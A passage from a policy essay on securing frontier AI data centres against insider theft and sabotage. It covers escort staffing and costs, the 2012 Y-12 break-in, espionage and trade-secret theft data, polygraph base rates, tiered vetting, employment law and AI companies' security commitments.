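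The draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit its Red Zones. In a SCIF, the site security manager reports problems to an accrediting official in the government. Under the draft, one employee could fill both roles while working for a company that wants the building open. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance private accreditation gives. A company could improve on it without new laws by paying an outside inspector who has the power to refuse accreditation. The company would also have to find its own specialists to search for hidden devices, since the teams that search SCIFs work for or under the US government.

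The draft also leaves some discretion over which parts of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether a company worries only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the loss of research ideas. This choice substantially affects how many people need an escort.

### What escorting costs

Suppose 20 outside workers a day, including cleaners, cooling engineers and cable installers, each spend four hours in a Red Zone. The company reads the rules strictly and has two cleared people accompany them.

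| Arrangement | Escort hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day | Escorts to employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker escorted singly | 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 | 20 | About 33 |
| Groups of four | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 | 5 | About 8 |
| 16 workers moved outside the zone, the other four in one group | 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 | About 2 |

The last column assumes that work happens every day of the year and that each escort works 220 shifts a year. Nuclear plants allow groups of four, but one escort can cover four people only if they stay together. A cleaner and a cable installer at opposite ends of a data hall need separate escorts.

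The number of escorts is also a security problem. Every escort must hold SenL-5, the level that the Task Force associates with custodians of the weights. If a company escorts each worker individually, it adds 33 people to its most trusted group to supervise 20 less trusted ones, which gives an adversary more people to approach. The company can limit the damage by giving escorts a badge but no computer account, so that an attacker who bribes one still has no access to the files.

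Putting the pumps, switchgear and filters in a Black Zone reduces the security burden most, because most of the people who maintain them then never come near a server. Similarly, under SCIF rules, utilities that serve other areas shouldn't run through a SCIF without special approval. But the Doel saboteur worked outside the most protected area, and an AI company that moves its cooling plant out of the Red Zone still has to guard it against damage. It can require two people on jobs that can stop the machines without requiring SenL-5 for every pump mechanic.

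The company could eliminate some visits by having custodians wipe their own desks and carry their own rubbish to the door, as small secure sites often do. It should then make sure that the cleaning contractor's staff don't lose hours, because giving them a grievance would make the rest of the building less safe.

### What an escort can notice

An escort who knows nothing about servers can still see whether the visitor goes to the right rack, takes out a phone, opens a second cabinet, or leaves with a bag that looks fuller. That is probably enough to deter most opportunists, and it gives honest workers a witness if something later goes missing.

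The same escort could watch a technician fit one of the memory interposers that researchers have built and take it for an ordinary spare part. Swapping a cable or using a service laptop to change a machine's settings would also look like normal work. The nuclear rules address this by requiring escorts to know which activities the visitor may carry out, and the construction surveillance technicians at overseas SCIFs are trained in the trade they watch. SLAC, a US physics laboratory in California, applies the same logic, though mainly for safety, by requiring people without the training for an area to go in with someone who has it.

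The SL5 Standard's escort rule does not mention technical skill. NIST's rule on maintenance staff does, and the SL5 Standard supplements NIST's controls without replacing them, so a careful reader would still conclude that escorts need technical skill. But a company in a hurry might hire guards for the job, vet them and assume that was enough. It would be better if the escort rule stated the skill requirement.

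Escorts can also lose focus. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Watching someone clean air filters for four hours is a similar task. Escorts can rotate and do something active, such as checking each step against a work order.

A company can also rely less on the escort to notice tampering. It can supply the spare parts from its own sealed stock and have an engineer who wasn't there compare photographs of the server from before and after the repair. A thief then has to corrupt both the escort and the engineer, which is harder if they work for different managers. The log that Thiergart and colleagues require is useful for the same reason, if someone reviews it.

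### The break-in at Y-12

Security rules that look convincing on paper can fail in practice, as they did at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They sang and chanted slogans there for 20 minutes before a single guard arrived, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Guards at a SCIF with open storage have at most 15 minutes to arrive.

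The alarms worked, but false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken, so nobody treated the signals as urgent. Oak Ridge Today reported that one critical camera in the $150 million security system had been out of order for about six months. When the activists beat on the walls with hammers, guards heard them and assumed they were maintenance workers.

The Y-12 guards took the intruders' noise for maintenance because of the site's routines, though the intruders hadn't pretended to be maintenance workers. This mistake is the part of the story most relevant to an AI data centre, where contractors work at all hours and a noise at 4 a.m. usually means a repair. Guards need a current list of who is working where that night, and they need to investigate any noise it doesn't explain. Escorts also help, because they can answer a radio call about the noise.

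*Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found "multiple system failures" at Y-12. It described inept responses to alarms, a failure to maintain important equipment and too much reliance on compensatory measures. These are stopgaps used when normal protection is out of order, such as an extra patrol in place of a broken camera. They are reasonable for a night or two, but at Y-12 they had become the normal arrangement.

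Some of the security problems at Y-12 came from the contracts. One company, WSI-Oak Ridge, supplied the guards, and another ran the plant. Security Magazine's *Audit finds multiple security lapses at Y-12 nuclear facility* reported that federal officials on the site told the auditors they didn't think they were allowed to intervene when a contractor left equipment broken. Some other sites repaired cameras and sensors within 24 hours, while Y-12 had only a goal of repairing them within 5 to 10 days. After the break-in, the plant's general manager and the leaders of the guard force lost their posts.

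An AI company that rents its data centre is in a similar position to the federal officials, or a weaker one, because it may not even be told that a camera has failed. A lease can fix this by setting a repair deadline, giving the company a live list of faulty equipment, and letting it post its own guard at the door, at the landlord's expense, until the camera works.

The department sent inspectors that August for a follow-up inspection of the guards' knowledge and skills. The day before officers were due to take the written test, one inspector noticed a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of the guard company official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that both the questions and the answers had leaked. The department had to rewrite the test.

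Self-accreditation would be vulnerable to the same temptation. A guard company whose contract depends on passing a test has a reason to get the questions early, and a security chief whose bonus depends on a building opening on time has a reason to overlook problems. Unannounced exercises are harder to prepare for. For example, a manager can ask someone the staff don't know to walk towards a Red Zone in overalls, and record how long it takes for anyone to stop them.

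The Y-12 intrusion shows how alarms and guarding can deteriorate at a site with a reputation for security. That night, the walls of the uranium building were more reliable than the procedures. The case offers little evidence about escorts, because the activists were outsiders who never entered the building.

### Would this slow AI development?

Many people who follow AI policy doubt that a leading company could accept security of this kind. They think the rules would slow research so much that a competitor that ignored them would take the lead, and the company would then be protecting an inferior model.

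For support work, the objection seems weak. Thirty-three escorts at $200,000 a year would cost less than $7 million, while 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. Slower repairs might be a bigger problem than the expense. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a run on 100,000 chips would have almost 50 unexpected interruptions a day, and technicians who had to wait for a second authorised person would quickly fall behind. Training need not wait for repairs, because operators can restart the run on spare machines and fix the faulty ones later, but the company would need more spares and enough people on the night shift.

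The restrictions would frustrate researchers more. They would work in windowless rooms without wireless devices, on a network without internet access. Inside the Weight Enclaves, the most protected part of that network, they couldn't write and run code interactively, because all code must be tested and digitally signed before it goes in. People who have worked in a SCIF will recognise the frustration, and researchers who dislike these conditions can usually find a job elsewhere.

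Thiergart and colleagues accept that speed matters. Their main reply is that a company doesn't have to follow these rules today, but needs to start now on whatever takes years, such as buildings and chips, so that it could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the task force's host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months. Thiergart and colleagues also confine the harshest restrictions to the Weight Enclaves. In the wider protected network, researchers and AI models can run experiments with code that hasn't passed full human review. Thiergart's team says that evidence may change its requirements, and asks companies to send it.

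Preparing the buildings early is sensible, since a company can't turn an occupied office into a Red Zone in a few months. The plan is less convincing about staff. A company that decides in January to reach SL5 by June would need to find dozens of vetted escorts and guards in that time, and most good candidates already have jobs. It could start by vetting its current guards and technicians and paying them more for the extra scrutiny. Running one data hall under the full rules well before the decision would give the crews some practice.

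The institute expects that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5. The task force sees automated research as the main use for its design. If AI systems do most of the experiments, fewer researchers would need to enter a Red Zone, and repair crews and cleaners would make up a larger share of the traffic through the vestibule.

Neither side has published a measurement of how much time the rules would add. MATS, a research training programme, says Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, and a trial there could provide one. The most useful result would be how many hours each repair takes with two people in the room, compared with one.

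## Who steals secrets, and what background checks can catch

Zones and escorts limit what people can do inside a building, and companies also decide who gets a badge. To decide well, they need to know what sort of people steal secrets and whether a check on their first day would have found anything wrong.

### Spies in government jobs

The fullest public count is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a US defence research body. It describes 209 US citizens who committed espionage or closely related crimes, mostly by passing on government secrets. The table shows the fields they worked in when they began.

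| Field | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and intelligence | 25 | 23 | 12 | 60 |
| Scientific and professional | 18 | 12 | 18 | 48 |
| General and technical | 10 | 22 | 11 | 43 |
| Support and administrative | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Support and administrative work accounts for about 15% of the total. The fields are broad, and a guard or an electrician could fit more than one, so 31 is only a rough estimate of the number an AI company would count as support staff.

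The miscellaneous group has grown the most. Its 17 recent members include a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk, an airline gate agent and someone whose menial jobs allowed them to watch military sites. Antonio Guerrero, a Cuban agent, did much the same in the 1990s as a labourer at a naval air station near Key West, where he reported on the aircraft that came and went. He had no clearance and passed on unclassified information. Observations like his wouldn't help anyone copy a file, but a saboteur could use them to learn when nobody is watching the electrical transformers.

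Guerrero was one of 62 people in the study who had no security clearance when they began. People without clearances made up 18% of the earliest group and 43% of the most recent one. Of the 62, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information, 16 passed on unclassified material, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. Only five stole classified information themselves. One was Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed closed congressional hearings. The FBI arrested him in 1985 for trying to sell transcripts to the Soviet Union.

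People without access usually needed somebody who had it, just as a cleaner at an AI company would need an engineer's login. Contractors made up 11% of those who began spying in the 1980s and 21% of those who began later. Herbig links the increase to the government's hiring of contractors after the attacks of September 2001.

These figures cover only people whose cases became public, and Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly others. The figures also can't show which jobs are riskiest, because nobody has counted how many clerks, analysts and truck drivers had the same opportunities and stayed honest.

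### Theft from companies

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division keeps a similar database on companies, drawn from court documents, press releases and news reports. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) identified 29 cases in which an insider stole intellectual property from an organisation in the United States to benefit a foreign one. More than 70% of these insiders were scientists or engineers. Twenty-five worked full time for the victim, one was a contractor, and the status of the other three is unknown. Among insiders who stole for a domestic beneficiary, only 21% were scientists or engineers.

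Collins and colleagues knew when the theft took place in 20 of the cases. In 14 of these the insider stole only during working hours, and in one only outside them. Copying files during the day looks like normal work for an engineer, but a cleaner at the same computer would attract attention at any hour.

Four insiders had no authorised computer access. They bribed colleagues, stole logins or talked people into helping. Most support staff working for an attacker would have to do the same.

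The cases favour technical staff, however. Collins and colleagues counted a theft only if the insider used information technology, so a cleaner who walked out with a folder would probably not appear. Many companies also dismiss thieves quietly, so those thefts may not appear either. System administrators would know better than most how to avoid leaving a trace. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, in a chapter published by InformIT, notes that the database contained no system administrator who had stolen intellectual property, and warns that some may be getting away with it.

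An article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a study of trade secret thefts in which insiders committed most of the crimes but had no discernible profile. In one of the article's examples, two engineers from Wyko Tire Technology, a supplier to the tyre maker Goodyear, were left without an escort in a Goodyear factory and photographed secret machinery with a phone, although they had been told not to. An IT manager at Wyko found the pictures in an email and sent them to Goodyear.

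### Linwei Ding

The best-known theft of AI secrets from a leading developer also involved an engineer. Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips, data centre hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

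In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft a "calculated breach of trust". In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He let the trade secret counts stand, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

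On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

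Joya Williams, the Coca-Cola assistant, was sentenced to eight years in prison for taking documents and a drink sample. The charges and the judges differed, so the two sentences are weak evidence of how courts rank the crimes. But an engineer thinking of stealing AI secrets would find Ding's sentence less frightening than Williams's.

A background check on Ding in 2019 could not have found a theft that began in 2022. Building security had a better chance of exposing him. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, which made him appear to be at work. Google discovered this from its camera footage. A guard who compared faces with badges might have noticed it the same day.

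### Are support staff a distraction?

These records support the objection that a company concentrating on cleaners and guards is focusing on the wrong people if engineers and scientists do most of the stealing. Remote hacking strengthens the objection, since a foreign service may not need anyone in the building. Herbig considered that theft across networks might eventually make spies obsolete. Insiders also steal remotely. The Software Engineering Institute (2011), the Carnegie Mellon body that houses CERT, found that 28% of the intellectual property thefts in its sample involved remote access.

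The usual argument is that a state intelligence service uses whichever route is weakest. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND listed 38 routes, and an attacker needs only one that works. As a company closes off its network, recruiting a technician becomes more attractive. The standard example is the Stuxnet operation at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. The thefts in CERT's database mostly come from companies with ordinary security, where an attacker had little need for such an elaborate operation.

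The reply is correct but incomplete. "Weakest" has to describe the whole route, and a bribed cleaner covers only the first part of the route to stealing weights, though sabotage takes fewer steps.

Even for sabotage, the published record points to technical staff. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT studied 49 cases of insider computer sabotage and found that 86% of the insiders held technical jobs. But the study covered only sabotage by computer, so it excluded physical sabotage, such as an electrician damaging equipment by hand.

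The objection is strongest against measures aimed only at support staff. Limits on outgoing traffic and two-person approval for weight transfers protect against bribed researchers as well as bribed technicians. Deep investigations of several thousand contract workers, however, would take a lot of money and attention. Whether those investigations are worthwhile depends on how well any check can identify the few people who would steal.

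### Ten spies among ten thousand

In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which the Department of Energy had requested after an espionage scare at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It assumed the test had an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can make the test easier or harder to fail, and the committee worked out the results for two settings.

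| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient, to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

Under the strict setting 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. This happens because innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to one. The test wrongly fails 16% of them, which seems tolerable until one multiplies it by 9,990:

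(0.80 × 10) ÷ (0.80 × 10 + 0.16 × 9,990) ≈ 0.5%

A test that catches 80% of spies would have to fail only about one in 1,250 innocent people for half of those who fail it to be spies. No known test of honesty is nearly that accurate.

If investigators spent 40 hours on each person who failed, they would need about 64,000 hours, or 32 people working for a year, and two of the ten spies would still have passed. The lenient setting saves most of that work but lets eight spies through.

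Ten spies in 10,000 is also a pessimistic assumption for most employers. With one spy among 10,000 employees, the strict setting would still fail about 1,600 innocent people, and the spy would have a one in five chance of passing.

A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In that case, testing the 1,606 again would leave about six spies and 256 innocent people. But a spy who has learned to beat one polygraph will probably beat the next. Herbig describes how Cuba trained Ana Montes and her recruiter, Marta Rita Velazquez, in 1985 and gave them practice polygraphs. Montes later passed a real one at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied for years.

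The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that fear of the test might deter some people or prompt some confessions, but found little good evidence of how often.

The same arithmetic applies to personality questionnaires, software that scores employees' behaviour for risk, and suspicion by colleagues. Wen Ho Lee, the scientist at the centre of the Los Alamos scare, reportedly passed a polygraph in December 1998, but the FBI later reviewed the charts and decided that he had failed. Lee spent about nine months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors then dropped 58 of the 59 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

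### What a check at hiring can find

Unlike a polygraph, a background check compares what applicants say about themselves with records. This works fairly well for facts, such as whether a person has the degree or conviction history they claim and whether their previous employer exists. Checks are therefore useful against impostors, though KnowBe4's North Korean hire passed one by using a real American's identity.

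Checks are much worse at predicting what someone will do years later. Over half of the spies in Herbig's recent group were 40 or older when they began, and 60% volunteered without being recruited. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s, so a search for debts would miss most of them. Similarly, certified fraud examiners find that more than four in five people caught committing fraud at work have no earlier fraud conviction.

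Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer whom almost no check at hiring would have caught. An outside party asked the engineer to lecture in his country of birth, and during the trip a foreign organisation offered him a consulting job. Over more than five years that organisation paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, worth an estimated $45 million or more. The employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign organisation.

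The engineer's employer might have caught him earlier by requiring him to report the trip and the offer, or by checking his outgoing email and faxes. Both are ordinary measures that apply after hiring, and the second doesn't depend on his honesty.

### Five levels of private vetting

The SL5 Task Force has tried to turn these ideas into a vetting system that a company can run without the government. The system, described by Thiergart and colleagues, assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the position gives to protected models and critical systems. The company reviews the assignments every year.

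| Level | Investigation | Repeated every | Monitoring | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form | 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Between 13 and 18 months | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Between 13 and 18 months | Heavier than SenL-2 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
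| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and references | Between 13 and 18 months | Heavier than SenL-3 | Notice of travel, agreement to two-person approval |
| SenL-5, custodians of weights | Form and interviews | 13 months | Intensive, covering work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire that the US government uses for clearances. The government's version is more than 100 pages long and covers topics including former homes, relatives abroad, debts and drug use. A company can collect the same answers, but it may check them only against sources that private employers can lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files to see whether a friend named on the form works for a foreign spy agency.

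Thiergart and colleagues admit this limit. They describe the scheme as the strongest version of a government clearance that companies can feasibly run alone, and leave open whether it is good enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They therefore treat two-person approval partly as a substitute for knowledge that private vetting can't provide. They also suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws that let the government share information with them.

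Rescreening every 13 to 18 months suits the evidence better than a single check at hiring, because people change. At the SenL-1 rate, his employer would have rescreened Ding about twice by the time his thefts started, and again afterwards. Whether that would have caught him depends on what he disclosed. A person who is selling secrets has a strong reason to leave the buyer off the form, so foreign contact reports mostly help honest employees report an odd approach early.

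The scheme gives every position a level, and every level uses the Private SF-86, so even a receptionist at the lowest level would have to give an intimate personal history to someone in the same company. The completed forms would also attract thieves, since a foreign intelligence service could use them to find a technician with gambling debts. The attackers who broke into the Office of Personnel Management took the government's own SF-86 forms. For office cleaners and reception staff, a company could reasonably rely on an identity check, a relevant criminal record check and references, and keep the long form for people who work near the weights without an escort.

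### What US law allows

Employers in the United States may investigate applicants, but several laws govern how they do it and what they do with the results.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most background reports that an outside firm compiles, including criminal and employment checks. The employer has to tell the applicant in a separate document that it will order a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. Reports sometimes include a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, and this step gives applicants a chance to point that out. Congress has exempted employers from the advance notice when they hire an investigator because they suspect misconduct, so a company can investigate a suspected thief without warning them.

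The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests to applicants or staff. A company may test an employee who had access if it is investigating a particular loss, such as industrial espionage or sabotage, and reasonably suspects that employee. Firms that supply guards may also test applicants for some sensitive posts, including posts that protect proprietary information. Federal law could therefore permit a guard contractor to test an applicant for the front desk at an AI company, while the company could not test an applicant who will handle the weights. California forbids private employers to require a polygraph, so a guard contractor there could not require one either.

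Fair chance rules limit how employers can use criminal records. In California an employer with five or more workers can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional job offer. If it then wants to withdraw the offer because of a conviction, it must weigh the seriousness of the offence, how long ago it was and the duties of the job, explain its preliminary decision in writing, and give the applicant at least five business days to reply.

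This kind of individual review seems to work. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader (2018) studied recruits with felony records whom the US military had admitted after reviewing each person closely. They were no more likely than other recruits to be discharged for bad conduct or poor performance, and they were promoted faster, though they were slightly more likely to commit an offence in service.

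California also restricts credit checks. An employer may order one for a job with access to trade secrets, such as weight custodian, but would struggle to justify one for a lobby cleaner.

The rules for building SCIFs favour US citizens, but federal immigration law forbids most employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An AI company without such a contract would probably be breaking the law if it wrote the SCIF rule into its hiring policy. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from non-citizens while trying to comply with export controls. The department also sued SpaceX that year for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

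Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately prohibits discrimination by national origin. Although 22 of the 29 insiders in the CERT study wanted to benefit an organisation in their country of birth, very few foreign-born people are spies. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including commercial spies and non-citizens, and 890 of them were foreign-born. About 45 million foreign-born people lived in the United States in 2019, or roughly 50,000 for each of those 890 spies. Screening by birthplace would raise far more false alarms than the polygraph and exclude a large share of an AI company's researchers. It would also miss the 583 spies who were born in the United States.

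Thiergart and colleagues name California's privacy and background check laws and the Illinois law on biometric data as obstacles to monitoring. The Illinois law requires employers to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, including through fingerprint readers on data centre doors, and allows workers to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### A German comparison

European employers generally have less freedom. Under EU data protection law, a private company may process criminal records only under official control or where legislation specifically permits it. An applicant's consent counts for little because applicants can't easily refuse.

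German employers may usually ask only about convictions that bear on the job, and German courts allow applicants to lie in response to a question the employer had no right to ask. A works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, also has a say over any technical system that could monitor staff. An AI company couldn't simply extend the monitoring it uses in San Francisco to a Munich office, even if every engineer had agreed in writing. However, the German government can itself vet people in sensitive posts at facilities it counts as vital.

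Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how to treat international offices or how to judge whether checks on non-US citizens are equivalent. If an office can't lawfully meet the standard for SenL-5, the simplest answer is to give it no way to access the weights.

### Turnover and the burden of being checked

Vetting is less useful when the people a company has checked soon leave, as cleaners and guards often do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in 2024 at about $36,000 for janitors and about $38,000 for security guards, and someone can leave such a job for another that pays fifty cents an hour more.

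Turnover among low-paid security staff can be very high. Before 2001, airlines hired contractors to screen passengers, and the contractors paid their screeners little. The US General Accounting Office found that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year from May 1998 to April 1999, and reached 416% at one.

San Francisco's airport then raised wages. Michael Reich, Peter Hall and Ken Jacobs of the University of California, Berkeley, found that turnover among its screeners fell from 95% a year to 19% as their hourly pay rose from $6.45 to $10. The study followed one airport while other things were also changing, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to those changes alone.

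A contractor that keeps 300 people on an AI campus would have to vet about 380 newcomers a year at 126% turnover, but only 57 at 19%. It could afford to investigate the smaller group much more carefully, and the guards on shift would know their colleagues well enough to notice a stranger. Higher wages may therefore improve security more than costlier checks on a workforce with high turnover.

Screening also burdens contract workers in ways that security budgets rarely include. They may fill in long forms without pay and wait weeks for approval before their first shift. Those who serve several clients may have to repeat this for each one. When a client rejects a worker, the contractor may send them elsewhere or offer no more hours, and the worker may never learn the reason. The notices required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act help only if a report led to the decision, and a phone call from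 the client asking for someone else doesn't produce a notice.

An AI company can fix much of this by contract. It can pay workers for the time vetting takes, accept a recent check by another client, and require written reasons and a review by someone outside the security team. It can also hire the workers directly. Google in 2014 and Apple in 2015 announced that they would put many of their Silicon Valley guards on their own payroll, with the benefits that other employees receive.

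Changing contractors creates another risk, because a site can lose all the contract staff who know it in a single weekend. California limits this risk by requiring a new cleaning contractor to keep the previous contractor's janitors for at least 60 days. Lawmakers passed the rule to protect workers, but it also helps security.

### Does fair treatment reduce the risk?

The 2005 study of computer sabotage gives the most direct evidence that grievances matter. In 92% of its cases, something bad had happened at work beforehand, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with a manager. Lonnie Denison's attack on the Californian grid operator fits this pattern. The figure can mislead because many people lose jobs or quarrel with their bosses, and hardly any of them sabotage computers. Treating every disappointed employee as a suspect would, like polygraph screening, flag mostly innocent people,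 and it would probably create new grievances.

Experiments on pay and theft provide better evidence about cause. The psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied three factories owned by one company, two of which cut wages by 15% for ten weeks after losing contracts. At one, managers held a meeting to explain the reasons at length and with evident regret. At the other, they gave a short, cool announcement. Employee theft rose at both, but considerably more where the explanation was poor, and it fell again once normal pay returned. There was no comparable rise at the third factory, which had not cut wages.

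Clara Xiaoling Chen and Tatiana Sandino (2012) found a similar pattern in US convenience stores. Shops that paid more than their local competitors lost less stock and cash to employee theft, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the shops and their neighbourhoods. The savings covered only part of the extra wages.

For a 2016 CERT report on positive incentives, Andrew Moore and colleagues surveyed a small group of people who run insider threat programmes. Organisations whose staff felt better supported tended to report less insider misconduct. The survey was too small to be conclusive, and causation could run the other way, since catching a thief may make a company a less pleasant place to work.

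All of this evidence concerns theft from shops and factories or ordinary misconduct. No study has tested whether better pay prevents espionage, and a state with a budget of $1 billion can outbid any cleaning contractor. Pay and respect could still make staff more likely to report an offer made to a coworker, which they may hear about. Raising pay by $10,000 a year for 300 guards, cleaners and technicians would cost $3 million a year, about 0.1% of the cost of 100,000 AI chips.

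## What AI companies have promised and what the rules require

No US law specifically requires an AI company to vet its cleaners, escort its electricians or pay its guards enough to keep them. Its obligations come from its own safety policies, a few new laws on AI and some voluntary pledges. Most of these cover insiders in some form, but they differ on whether insiders are everyone who works in the building or only people who can reach the weights.

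The pledges go back to July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would invest in "insider threat safeguards", among other things, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Under the White House's own, more specific text, companies would give access to unreleased weights only to people whose jobs required it, and would run an insider threat detection programme like the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets.

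Most later texts also start with protecting the weights, so they deal first with engineers and administrators. This makes sense for preventing theft but does little about an electrician who could halt a training run.

### Anthropic's exception

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to what a model can do. Under the 2025 versions, a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make weapons of mass destruction needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 security was meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not state programmes that target the company specifically, for example by recruiting an insider.

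On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 security requirement. The term roughly means people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can ask for more access. Eight days later Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for lowering the requirement just before it had to meet it, and thought the exception might cover much of the technical staff.

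Anthropic could reasonably answer that stopping an engineer who works on the weights every day is much harder than stopping an outsider, and that it shouldn't promise something it can't yet do. But the exception applies oddly to support staff. The promise still covers a cleaner who steals a password for money, because cleaners have no access to the systems that hold weights. It may not cover a data centre technician who repairs those machines every night, because the technician has lasting physical access. A cleaner or technician who works for a foreign intelligence service may also fall outside it.

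Many of the protections would also work against non-research staff. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls in place, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The standard also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment, such as a rented data centre, would meet the same criteria.

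Anthropic published a third version of the policy in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do together. Many plans moved into a roadmap of public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. These records could reveal a researcher copying a checkpoint at an unusual hour. They wouldn't cover cleaners and guards, who do no development work, unless Anthropic added door records.

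### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security controls for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. These controls limit people to the access their job requires and treat no user or device as trusted by default. They apply to anyone with an account, including outsourced help desk agents, but not to cleaners without one.

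Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, Google could meet its recommendation for a model that helps with cyberattacks without being able to stop a dishonest technician. It would need to be able to once a model could greatly speed up AI research. SL2's building rules, such as visitor logs, would still apply to support staff.

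Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes baseline controls to protect weights from theft or tampering "by internal and external threat actors". These controls are broader than RAND's levels because they also cover tampering. Meta doesn't specify in that passage whether "internal" includes the employees of a cleaning or repair contractor.

Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, including an overview of how it protects weights against internal and external threats. Outsiders could then compare these overviews from one model to the next. If Meta plans to publish a model's weights, protecting them matters only until release.

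The same framework describes a channel for reporting breaches of Meta's rules and risks to public safety, anonymously if the person prefers. It protects "all employees" who report in good faith. Contractors' staff would need the same protection to feel safe using the channel. A guard who reports that a data hall door has been propped open for a week may be accusing the client, the landlord or the guard's own employer, and any of them could end the guard's assignment.

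### The European code

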